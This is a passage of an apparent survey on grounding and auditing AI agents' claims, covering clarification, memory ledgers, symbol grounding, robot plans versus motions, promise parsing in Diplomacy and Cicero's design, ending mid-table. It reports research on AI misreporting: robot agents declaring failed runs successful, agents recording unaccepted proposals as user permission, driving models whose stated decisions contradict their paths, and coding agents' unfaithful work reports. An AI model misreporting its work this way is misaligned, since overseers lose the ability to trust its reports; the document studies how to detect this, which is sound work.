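Newer models sometimes ask too much. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Telling a model to ask may not solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

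Even a well-timed question helps only if the model uses the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a model's activations to decide when the model should ask for clarification. Task success with the detector came within 0.08 of that of a version given the correct moments to ask, but across four models the detector did not reliably improve on the model alone. They conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in how models use clarifications.

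Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested whether partners build on what they have established. In each of four rounds, one partner described the same 12 similar-looking baskets in order, and the other had to pick them out of 16. Pairs of humans became more accurate by 4.0 percentage points per round and used about 75 fewer words each time, because they settled on short names for the baskets. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round. Its descriptions shrank about as fast as the humans', but they reused less and less of the earlier wording, so the person could not rely on names they had agreed on. The researchers had turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick, and it might do better with reasoning on.

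### Proposals that nobody accepted

An agent with a long memory can also mistake its own suggestion for something the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes to decline all future sales pitches. If the user accepts, the assistant should decline a pitch that arrives weeks later, but if the user moves on without responding, it should ask the user when the pitch arrives.

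Chen and colleagues tested four small or inexpensive models on 160 such scenarios, with several kinds of memory. An agent scored a point for a pair only if it acted in the first version and asked in the second. The best combination of model and memory scored 0.23, no better than an agent that chose between acting and asking by tossing a coin, which would score 0.25 on average. Even with the whole conversation, no model scored above 0.14.

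Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made the problem worse when they wrote to memory. When they kept a proposal that the user had not accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Anyone who later checked an agent's action against its memory would find a record of permission that the user never gave.

Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. The agent must consult the ledger before any consequential action. With the whole conversation available, this raised DeepSeek's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. But it is harder to tell what real users have accepted than it was with the users in the test. In WildChat, users accepted 41.3% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24.3%. The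 tested agents responded similarly whether a user had implicitly accepted a proposal or had not taken it up.

### Agreement and truth

Two people can decide together what a word means. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet, which works as long as Barbara knows what he means. Chandu and colleagues extend this to conversations between people and machines, and consider it enough for both sides to agree on the truth value of a term, even if it differs from "the ground truth." That is reasonable for nicknames and shortcuts but not for reports, because an airline's baggage policy stays the same even if a customer and an agent agree that a suitcase travels free.

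Shared understanding matters more for persuasion. England can hardly persuade Germany to move to Sweden if Germany thinks the message is about Denmark. Deception also depends on shared understanding. Germany's false promise draws England's fleet into a useless support order only if England understands exactly what Germany has promised, so carefully checking that they understand each other would make the lie more effective.

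## Grounding in robotics: tying words to objects and feasible actions

In Diplomacy, England and Germany can work out which province "there" means because both can see the board. A robot told to "put the mug in the cupboard" has to connect "mug" with an object around it and "put" with a movement its arm can make. Some researchers think all meaning depends on links like these, so a system that has learned only from text means nothing by what it writes. If they are right, it may seem odd to ask whether a language model's message about a refund is true.

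### Words defined by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Reading everything ever written in Chinese would not help. Codebreakers can decipher lost languages from texts only because they already speak a language and have experience of the world.

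Harnad criticizes programs that handle symbols purely by their shape, according to explicit rules. People can read the symbols as being about horses, but that interpretation comes from the people. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to machines that learn from text, since text also consists of symbols.

Harnad's solution starts from perception. To identify a horse, a system needs a detector, probably a learned one, for the features that separate horses from donkeys and other things it might confuse with them. If it also has a detector for stripes, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Only a base set of words needs a direct link to the senses, and the rest are linked through definitions that build on those words. "Refund" could presumably be linked through words for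 money and giving things back.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, argue that a learner must act and deal with other people as well as perceive. A system that had watched endless video might tell whether a car will fit through a tunnel, but they expect it to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown either. Under the tests they propose, a system has not reached the level of perception if it can do its task without perceiving anything, and it has not reached the level of action if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences.

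Bisk and colleagues thought that training on more text was reaching diminishing returns. GPT-3, with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, still got about a quarter of the items wrong on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Language models have since improved much more than this suggested, but many now also train on images, so their progress doesn't show how much text alone can teach.

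### Whether text can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower claim, that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to recover i. What a speaker communicates is about something outside language, though it need not be physical, and bank accounts and file systems are among their examples. If training supplies only the expressions, they argue, nothing in it reveals what the expressions are paired with.

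In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, "Cool idea, great job!" is enough. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

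This last step depends on an intuition about how far prediction can go, and that intuition is much less convincing now. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could still argue that this advice reflects patterns in what people have written about bears, and that people will always find new things to talk about.

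Their evidence from children is more concrete. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room, but not from a recording on television. These studies provide little evidence about how machines learn, since machines can take in far more words than any child hears.

Bender and Koller also describe tests they would accept. A system trained only on Java source code, without sample inputs or outputs, would have to run a program correctly. One trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would have to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They concede that real collections of code contain unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and they count these as partial grounding. This concession makes their argument harder to refute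 but limits its scope, because ordinary text contains a lot of similar material, such as worked sums and logs of commands followed by their results. A language model that correctly predicts a program's output therefore doesn't refute them, but their argument may not apply to that model.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words in a model's output refer to things in the world. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because it reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying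 anything about anyone.

A language model also gets its words from text with this kind of history, so it may not need any experience of Peano to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to the community of people who use the word, and they treat models' ordinary conversation as initial evidence that it does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some models, particularly those trained on human feedback, already have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. They consider a body or a camera neither necessary nor sufficient for these relations, and they leave open whether the models understand anything. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Pavlick (2023) as holding a similar view of how models' words might refer.

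Harnad would test whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for, while Mandelkern and Linzen would look at how the system acquired its words. A model could therefore fail Harnad's test on horses even though its word "horse" refers to horses. The two positions are also more compatible than they seem, because Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn from text which things its words stand for, and the words might stand for those things anyway.

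### From toy blocks to kitchens

Roboticists can make progress without resolving this dispute. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) separates the question of how a machine could have meaning at all from the task of getting it to link words to types of object. It treats the second problem as one that can be solved, but not by philosophers.

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, developed at MIT in 1968, linked words to a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, the program's code fixed what "red," "block" and "move" corresponded to in that world. Given the command "Pick up a big red block," SHRDLU parsed the sentence, searched for a matching block and worked out which actions were possible. A built-in rule that two blocks cannot be in the same place let it discard impossible interpretations.

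SHRDLU could also answer questions about what it had done and why, because it kept a complete model of the blocks and a history of its actions. The model and the blocks were the same data, so barring programming errors, its reports were automatically true.

A physical robot has to guess which objects a command refers to. Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, described a system for a robotic forklift that could follow commands such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck." The system splits a command into phrases and proposes an object, place, path or event for each. If λₖ is a phrase and Γₖ is the set of things proposed for it, the system looks for the combination that maximises

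∏ P(λₖ correctly describes Γₖ)

where the product runs over all the phrases. "The tire pallet" and "the truck" are matched to objects, and the verb to a movement of the forklift. A plan that takes the right pallet but leaves it beside the truck scores badly on "on the truck," which pulls down the whole product. The system learned these probabilities from commands paired with robot actions.

Even when a robot knows what an instruction refers to, it may not be able to carry it out from where it is. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gives the robot a list of skills with short descriptions. A language model estimates how relevant each skill k is to the instruction. A value function, learned separately, estimates the robot's chance of completing the skill from its current state s. The robot picks the skill with the highest score:

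score(k) = P(k is useful given the instruction) × P(k succeeds in s)

If a failed skill achieves nothing, the score is roughly the chance that trying skill k will make progress. Suppose someone says, "I spilled my coffee, can you help?" while the robot is standing in front of a drinks can and the sponge is across the room. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Relevance to the instruction | Chance of success now | Score |
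|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the can | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The robot goes to find a sponge. It would have reached for a sponge that was out of range if it had considered only relevance, and it would have picked up the can if it had considered only feasibility. Once the robot is next to the sponge, the chance of picking it up successfully might rise to 0.85 and the relevance of doing so to 0.70, for a combined score of 0.595. These scores are forecasts, so a high score for picking up the sponge does not show that the robot is holding it.

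### Believed and actual success

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, March 2026) compared what robot agents reported with what had happened. A language model controlled a simulated robot, an arm on a moving base, by calling tools to look around, move, grab and place objects. To finish, the model called another tool to report whether it believed it had succeeded. The researchers then checked the state of the world in the simulation engine.

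The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. The second, which agents attempted only after completing the first, was to swap the mug and the cube. Swapping is harder because the robot can hold only one object at a time, so it has to put one down in a temporary spot.

| Model | Runs, putting away | Actual success | Runs, swapping | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
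| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

All three models that failed some runs judged at least some of those runs successful. DeepSeek V3.1 judged every run successful, so it was wrong in about 75 of its attempts to swap the objects. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have recognised a failure. Its perfect score on the second task rests on only 16 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. All four models date from 2025, and the researchers ran Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3.1 in compressed versions that may have performed worse than the originals.

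The simulator gave the models a written list of nearby objects and their locations, so errors in visual perception can't explain the false reports. The robot counted as holding an object once its arm came close enough, and each tool reported whether it had worked. Shaji and colleagues had therefore largely linked words to objects for the models, but the models still misjudged the outcome. In some runs, a model would not start a task because it wrongly treated the task as finished.

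False beliefs could also affect later runs. The agents saved their reports to a memory that they could search before starting a new task, so a failure could be stored as an example of success. Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping the objects as its memory grew. Shaji and colleagues suspect that mislabelled memories were the reason, which is plausible but uncertain because the effect of memory varied between models and tasks. They recommend that something other than the agent check whether a task succeeded before the report enters memory.

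### Written plans and executed motions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Some of these models first write out a plan, which works like a commitment. (Cicero goes the other way, writing its messages from moves it has already planned.)

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that correctly planned to pick up a can of soup but then grasped the cream cheese. In one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the movements. The researchers attribute the mismatch between plans and movements partly to training, which teaches a model to imitate examples of both without directly rewarding it for carrying out its own plan.

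Their remedy is to check the movement before the robot makes it. For each step of the plan, the model proposes ten sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. GPT-4o compares the plan with an image of the starting scene and one of the predicted result, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On familiar tasks, robots using this method succeeded 94 to 97% of the time. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points ahead of the next best method.

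The tests took place in simulation, so the method could predict results by running copies of the same simulated world. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could let a bad movement pass the check. The check also can't help if all ten proposals are wrong.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drive cars. Each model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision such as "yield" and then produces a path for the car. Gemini 3.1 Pro made five checks on whether these parts were consistent with each other, using about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The results below are for three versions of one model, each trained differently.

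| Training | Justification fits decision | Decision fits path | Justification fits path | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Then rewarding accurate paths | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Then rewarding accurate paths and consistency | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The justification nearly always fitted the decision, but each fitted the path much less often. Someone reading only the text would have seen little wrong with this part of the reasoning. Rewarding consistency improved it but made the paths slightly less accurate. The reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgments, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match those judgments. But Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on about 88% of examples, both when comparing the justification with the path and when comparing the decision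 with the path, so the large gap between text and motion is probably real.

Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards into 66 of the scenes. When they added a cyclist, the version rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it needed to slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, a separate driving model, produced a plan to yield but steered without braking. The version rewarded for consistency responded appropriately and in line with its reasoning in 7.6% of the edited scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. This is a difference of about two scenes, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

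A robot's written plan can match its motion without causing it. Foutter and colleagues count a written decision as controlling a car only if replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" makes the car turn right. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a simpler measure for robots. It forces the model to choose a movement Aᵢ after only the first i steps of its written reasoning, then measures the distance between Aᵢ and the final movement A. A large distance suggests that the later steps affected the movement, but a robot whose movements depend heavily on its plan can still pick up the wrong object.

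### Before and after the action

A robot needs to link words to objects before it acts, because a mistake sends its arm to the wrong place. An auditor needs the same links afterwards to check the robot's messages. If the robot reports "I put the mug in the cupboard," the auditor has to know which object is the mug and what counts as being in the cupboard, and then look up where the mug was at the time. Unlike the robot, the auditor doesn't need to plan a grasp or estimate its chance of success.

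However, the auditor needs a trusted record, even though a robot can act without one. In Shaji and colleagues' experiments, that record was the state of the simulation engine. The agent's memory could not have replaced it because it contained the agent's own reports. The auditor should also identify objects independently. If the robot mistakes the cream cheese for the soup and the auditor relies on the same vision system, the auditor will accept the false report "I picked up the soup".

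The checks on plans fall between these two stages. Wu and colleagues compare a plan with a predicted result, and Foutter and colleagues compare it with a path the car has not yet driven. Either check can catch a mismatch early, but neither can show what the robot or car then did.

An auditor can do all this without deciding whether the model understands the word "mug." A shop's till understands nothing, but its receipt is wrong if it reads "refund: 20 dollars" and the till paid out 10. Bender and Koller distinguish what a speaker intends from a sentence's conventional meaning, which belongs to the language and can be tested against the facts. In their story, the octopus's replies get their meaning from the islander, who reads them as English. An auditor can read "your refund has been processed" as a customer would and look for the payment. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's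 words may refer to things by themselves, the auditor checks the same payment and reaches the same verdict.

Harnad presents symbol grounding as a problem for explaining minds, not for AI in general. He sees no reason to demand that the symbols in a working program have meaning of their own, though he suspects that grounding them would improve robots and machine vision.

Whether the model understands its words matters again when the auditor wants to call a false message a lie, because that depends on what the model believed. If "refund" means nothing to the model, it is hard to see how the message could contradict any belief the model has about refunds.

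## Can a claim or promise be recovered reliably from ordinary language?

An auditor who reads "your refund has been processed" knows roughly which payment to look for. Diplomacy players write more loosely. A program that checks their promises has to turn each message into an exact order before comparing it with the orders the player gave. If it misreads the message, it may report a betrayal that never happened.

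### From a sentence to an order

Written as an order, England's promise to Germany is

F NWY S F SKA - SWE

The fleet (F) in Norway supports (S) the fleet in the Skagerrak in its move to Sweden. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) gives a similar example, "A MAR S A PAR - BUR," in which an army (A) in Marseille supports an army in Paris in its move to Burgundy. But England wrote only "I will support you there," which doesn't name the units or the destination.

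To work out the order from the sentence, Wongkamjan and colleagues used abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. The points of the graph are concepts, and labelled links show their roles. Here "support" is at the centre, linked to "I" as the supporter, "you" as the recipient, and "there" as the place. Different wordings can share a concept. The researchers' guide for Diplomacy, for instance, puts "betray," "stab," "traitor" and "treason" under one heading.

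The graph still isn't an order, because most of the order's parts are not in the sentence.

| Part of the order | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of order | Support | The word "support" |
| Player giving support | England | The sender of the message |
| Player receiving support | Germany | The recipient of the message |
| Destination | Sweden | The sentence before |
| Supporting unit | Fleet in Norway | The board |
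| Supported unit | Fleet in the Skagerrak | The board |

Even the board may not show which fleet a promise refers to. If England also had a fleet in Denmark, which borders Sweden too, either fleet could keep the promise. A program that linked the promise only to the fleet in Norway would wrongly mark it as broken if England used the fleet in Denmark.

Some earlier Diplomacy programs avoided the problem by negotiating in DAIDE, a formal language in which each part of a proposal has a fixed position. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) allows a graph to leave parts out, which suits the way people write, but someone has to fill in the missing parts before checking the promise.

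### Training a parser on Diplomacy

Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators draw graphs for 8,878 utterances from the earlier games without Cicero. The annotators could see who was writing to whom, the season and the positions on the map.

| What the utterance contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No move | 4,412 | 49.7% |
| A move with a detail missing, such as the unit's type, location or nationality | 3,306 | 37.2% |
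| Agreement to something unstated | 562 | 6.3% |
| Full information about a move | 598 | 6.7% |

"Lemme think about your idea" belongs in the first row. "I'm moving to Brest" omits which unit is moving. Even among utterances related to a move, only about one in seven included all the details.

The researchers then trained a parser, a program that produces these graphs. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures how much of the parser's graph matches the annotators', from 0 to 100. A parser trained on general English scored 22.8, and training on the Diplomacy graphs raised this to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient to the input, and encoding that information separately, raised the score to 65.4. Replacing pronouns with country names, and abbreviations with full province names, brought it to 66.6.

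SMATCH gives partial credit, so a graph with one wrong province can score well even though the order built from it is wrong. The score above therefore doesn't mean the parser parsed two thirds of the messages correctly.

### Broken promises and false alarms

The researchers tested the whole detector by comparing its results on 4,792 messages with experts' judgments of which were lies. The detector flagged 39 broken commitments, 20 of which the experts considered lies, and missed another 8 lies. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 20/39, or 51%, and its recall (the share of lies it found) was 20/28, or 71%. For persuasion, precision was 81% and recall was 72%.

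Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would have classified only one message fewer correctly.

The two definitions may explain why precision was so much lower for broken commitments. When the parser misreads a promise, the move it extracts will usually be missing from the speaker's orders, so the mistake looks like a broken commitment. When it misreads a suggestion, the move will usually be missing from the hearer's orders, so the parser may miss a successful suggestion but will rarely report a false one.

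In one false alarm, Italy agreed to a plan for a retreat from Serbia if Serbia "gets dislodged." The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not going there. Given short replies such as "Sure," the parser also sometimes extracted moves that nobody had mentioned.

Some of the 19 apparent false alarms may not be parsing errors, though. An expert might not call a broken promise a lie if the player had changed plans, and a lie about an alliance counts as a miss even if the parser read it correctly. The test therefore mixes parsing errors with cases where a broken commitment and a lie are different things.

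### Correcting the counts

These error rates matter for the finding that people broke commitments to Cicero more often than Cicero broke commitments to them. If a detector flags n messages, the estimated true number is

n × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the cases the detector missed. The last row of the table uses hypothetical precision figures, with recall still at 71% for both speakers.

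| | People to Cicero | Cicero to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5,151 | 6,960 |
| Flagged by the detector | 63 (1.22%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Corrected with 51% precision and 71% recall | 45 (0.88%) | 38 (0.55%) |
| Corrected with hypothetical precision of 35% for people and 63% for Cicero | 31 (0.60%) | 47 (0.68%) |

If the detector's precision is the same for both speakers, both counts shrink by the same proportion and people still have the higher rate. Cicero has the higher rate if precision is more than about 1.6 times as high for its messages as for people's. This would happen if, hypothetically, precision were 35% for people and 63% for Cicero. Those figures are compatible with the published result, since the detector flagged 98 messages from people and 130 from Cicero across all 24 games, which would make the average precision 51%.

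The paper's appendix reports one set of results for all speakers together, so it is unclear whether the detector was equally accurate for Cicero and for people. Cicero's messages may be easier to parse than a person's casual reply because it generates them from planned moves, but the parser learned from messages written by people, which may make it more accurate for theirs. The overall precision is also uncertain because it is based on only 39 flagged messages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 66%.

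The persuasion result is harder to overturn, because people persuaded human listeners about twice as often as Cicero did. Even if the detector's recall was the same for both and every success it recorded for Cicero was real, nearly half of the successes it recorded for people would have to be false for the two success rates to be equal.

How accurately promises can be identified can differ depending on which model wrote them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that promise things they can't do, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when nothing will run again until the user writes. A language model picked out the promises, and the researchers compared its choices with people's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the match ranged from 0.56 for Qwen3.5 9B's responses to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B's. Agreement on the final verdict about each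 response varied much less, so differences in how accurately promises are identified don't always carry over to the verdicts.

### Asking for an explicit decision

Having the speaker mark its claim in a fixed form can avoid the need for a parser. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the two approaches using language models that played Texas Hold'em poker and reasoned in writing before each action. Wang wanted to know how often a model's stated decision contradicted its action.

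One program searched the model's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the decision. The other read the decision from a line where the model had to write "DECISION:" followed by its choice.

| Model | Contradictions, from free text | Decisions it could read | Contradictions, from the marked line | Decisions it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
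| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |

Players mention several options while considering a hand, and the phrase-matching program often picked one that the model had rejected. If the marked lines give the true rate, about one in 38 of the contradictions the program found for Haiku was real. This figure is rough because the two methods covered different sets of decisions.

The comparison is a good reason to distrust crude text matching, but it is weaker evidence about free text in general, since a person reading the same reasoning would have made far fewer mistakes. The required line may also change the behaviour it measures. A model that has just written "DECISION: raise" only has to repeat the word in its action, so contradictions between the two should be rare.

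The marked line also doesn't show whether the decision follows from the reasoning. In another test, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to pay off, and a rule for choosing an action. In one hand it put these chances at 42% and 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it announced a call and described the hand as marginal. About a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify were of this kind, and nearly all of those were too cautious. Checking the announced decision against the action would not have caught them.

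### What a fixed format leaves out

In the simple games that Shi and colleagues used, an announcement is one of the permitted actions, such as a number of fish to catch, from 0 to 5. Checking it takes a single comparison and no interpretation. But a format like this covers only the claims its designer expected.

Sometimes the designer can add what is missing. In one game against Cicero, France and Germany agreed over several messages to keep their border clear, and Germany then moved into Ruhr. The detector looked back only one message, so it couldn't follow an exchange this long. But a form could easily record a promise to stay out of Ruhr, and the order sheet would show whether Germany kept it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) checks coding agents' reports in a similar way, accepting a claim such as "I did not modify the config" if the log shows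 no action on that file.

Vague alliances, hints and omissions are harder to put into a structured form, and better parsing wouldn't help much. Wongkamjan and colleagues' value-based detector missed 41 lies that contained no proposal, all of them about something other than moves. When the researchers corrected the parser's output by hand for the other missed lies, the detector caught only about five more.

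A speaker may also say different things in a structured form and in conversation. Some of the coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied kept a structured task list and also described their plans in prose. The two matched poorly, with an average score of 0.275 out of 1. The agents typically wrote the list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code. An auditor who checked only the list would miss much of what the agent had told the user it would do.

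A company could reasonably require a support agent to enter the amount and transaction number of every refund in fixed fields. It would still need to read the rest of the message, because an agent can fill in the fields correctly and mislead the customer in the next sentence.

### Language models as readers

Language models can now do much of this reading, and on narrow tasks they agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a model had to pick out which details from a list a simulated user had revealed in a reply. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.80 and 0.79, and theirs with each other was 0.84. (These are values of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.)

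Messages in Diplomacy are harder to label, even for people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to label messages for eight tactics, such as apologising, giving reasons and proposing moves. Three experts agreed with one another at 0.678 on a similar scale. The models agreed with the experts moderately well, and more closely than paid crowd workers did. The models recognised apologies and compliments well but were less reliable on messages about moves, which matter most for checking promises. Clear instructions and examples made more difference than the choice of model.

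Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to extract the steps that coding agents said they would take. Of the 171 steps it listed, 33 were not in the text. Some of these came from plans the agent was describing rather than proposing. The model missed no steps in 41 of the 50 passages the researchers checked.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) improved a model's detection of false or unsupported claims by giving it more guidance. Their detector splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the record of the agent's work, using a list of common kinds of misstatement. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims with a precision of 91%. The same model, asked only to find such claims, found 60% with a precision of 79%.

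Better extraction can change a count without changing the conclusion. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) used pattern matching to find references to objects in agents' messages. On a sample of 60 messages, a language model found 3.3 times as many references. The number of references to things in neither agent's picture of the world rose fourfold, but the balance between objects known only to the speaker and objects known to both barely changed.

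High agreement on one set of messages does not guarantee high agreement on another. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 94% of the responses that their model flagged as containing a promise did contain one, though the model found only 69% of the responses that contained promises. When they ran it on logs of real conversations with older chatbots, people checked 49 apparent empty promises and confirmed only 7. Most of the rest came from stories, emails and other text that the user had asked for, or from the chatbot describing what it was about to do in the same reply. Correcting for these false positives cut the estimated rate from 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies to about 0.39.

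A second model can't reliably catch the first one's mistakes, since both may make the same ones. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), two OpenAI models labeled 200 messages about agents' promises almost identically, and their agreement extended to the labels that a human annotator disputed.

Even when a claim is clear, a model may misjudge whether the record supports it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a model whether logs supported the claims in agents' reports. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Agreement between the model and the person was only 0.185, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Duffy and colleagues also use language models, both to identify promises in Diplomacy and to check whether they were kept, so a mistake in either step can be recorded as a broken promise.

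## Does choosing an action first make an agent's words reliable?

If an agent chose its move first and wrote its message from that move, an auditor would have less to interpret, because the move behind each sentence would already be recorded. Meta built Cicero to work this way. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* and report that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in 40 online games, while the 82 people it faced averaged 12.4%.

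Cicero writes its messages from an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and for the player it is writing to. Suppose Cicero plays Germany and plans to move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden with England's support. A language model takes the German and English orders and writes a message such as "Could you support me into Sweden?"

### Learning to write from a plan

To train this language model, the researchers needed messages paired with the plans behind them. They had 12.9 million messages and the players' orders from 40,408 games between people, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote.

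Treating a player's final orders as the plan behind their messages would have taught the model to lie. If a human playing Germany wrote "I'll move to Sweden" and then attacked Norway, the model would learn to say it was moving to Sweden whenever it planned to attack Norway. Final orders are also a poor guide to what an honest player intended if the player changed plans after writing.

The researchers instead trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. They first tried to remove turns in which players had lied. A language model estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn," and the researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

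The researchers then ran the intent model on every message. They gave it the conversation only up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. This pushed the model to predict the orders that the message suggested, so Germany's false promise should be paired with a move to Sweden. On a small set of messages that they labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right order 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

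Finally, they trained the dialogue model to reproduce each human message from the board, the earlier conversation and the inferred intent.

### From a plan to a message

During a game, Cicero starts by predicting what everyone else will do. It assumes that each player i wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do in that position, after that conversation. Player i's policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible moves, is the one that maximises

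uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected result, τᵢ is the policy of a model that imitates human players, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. Because τᵢ depends on the conversation, a promise from England raises the probability Cicero assigns to the promised move, but by less if England would do better by breaking its word.

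Cicero then picks its own move a to maximise

u(a) + λ ln τ(a)

where u(a) is Cicero's expected result and τ(a) is how likely a person in its seat would be to play a after the same conversation. It settles on a single move so that its messages and its orders have the same source. For the recipient's half of the intent, it considers the moves the recipient might plausibly make and selects the one that is best for Cicero. That half therefore works as a request, not a forecast.

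The dialogue model writes candidate messages from the intent, and several filters reject the bad ones. A group of classifiers filters out nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test. The intent filter rejects messages that would make the planned moves seem less likely. The value filter estimates how the other players would respond to each candidate and rejects those that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable, such as a message telling a player where Cicero is about to attack them.

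Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its most recent plan.

### How much the plan helped

Bakhtin and colleagues compared the full dialogue model with two versions that had less information. Two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version had written each one.

| Information available to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
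|---|---|---|---|
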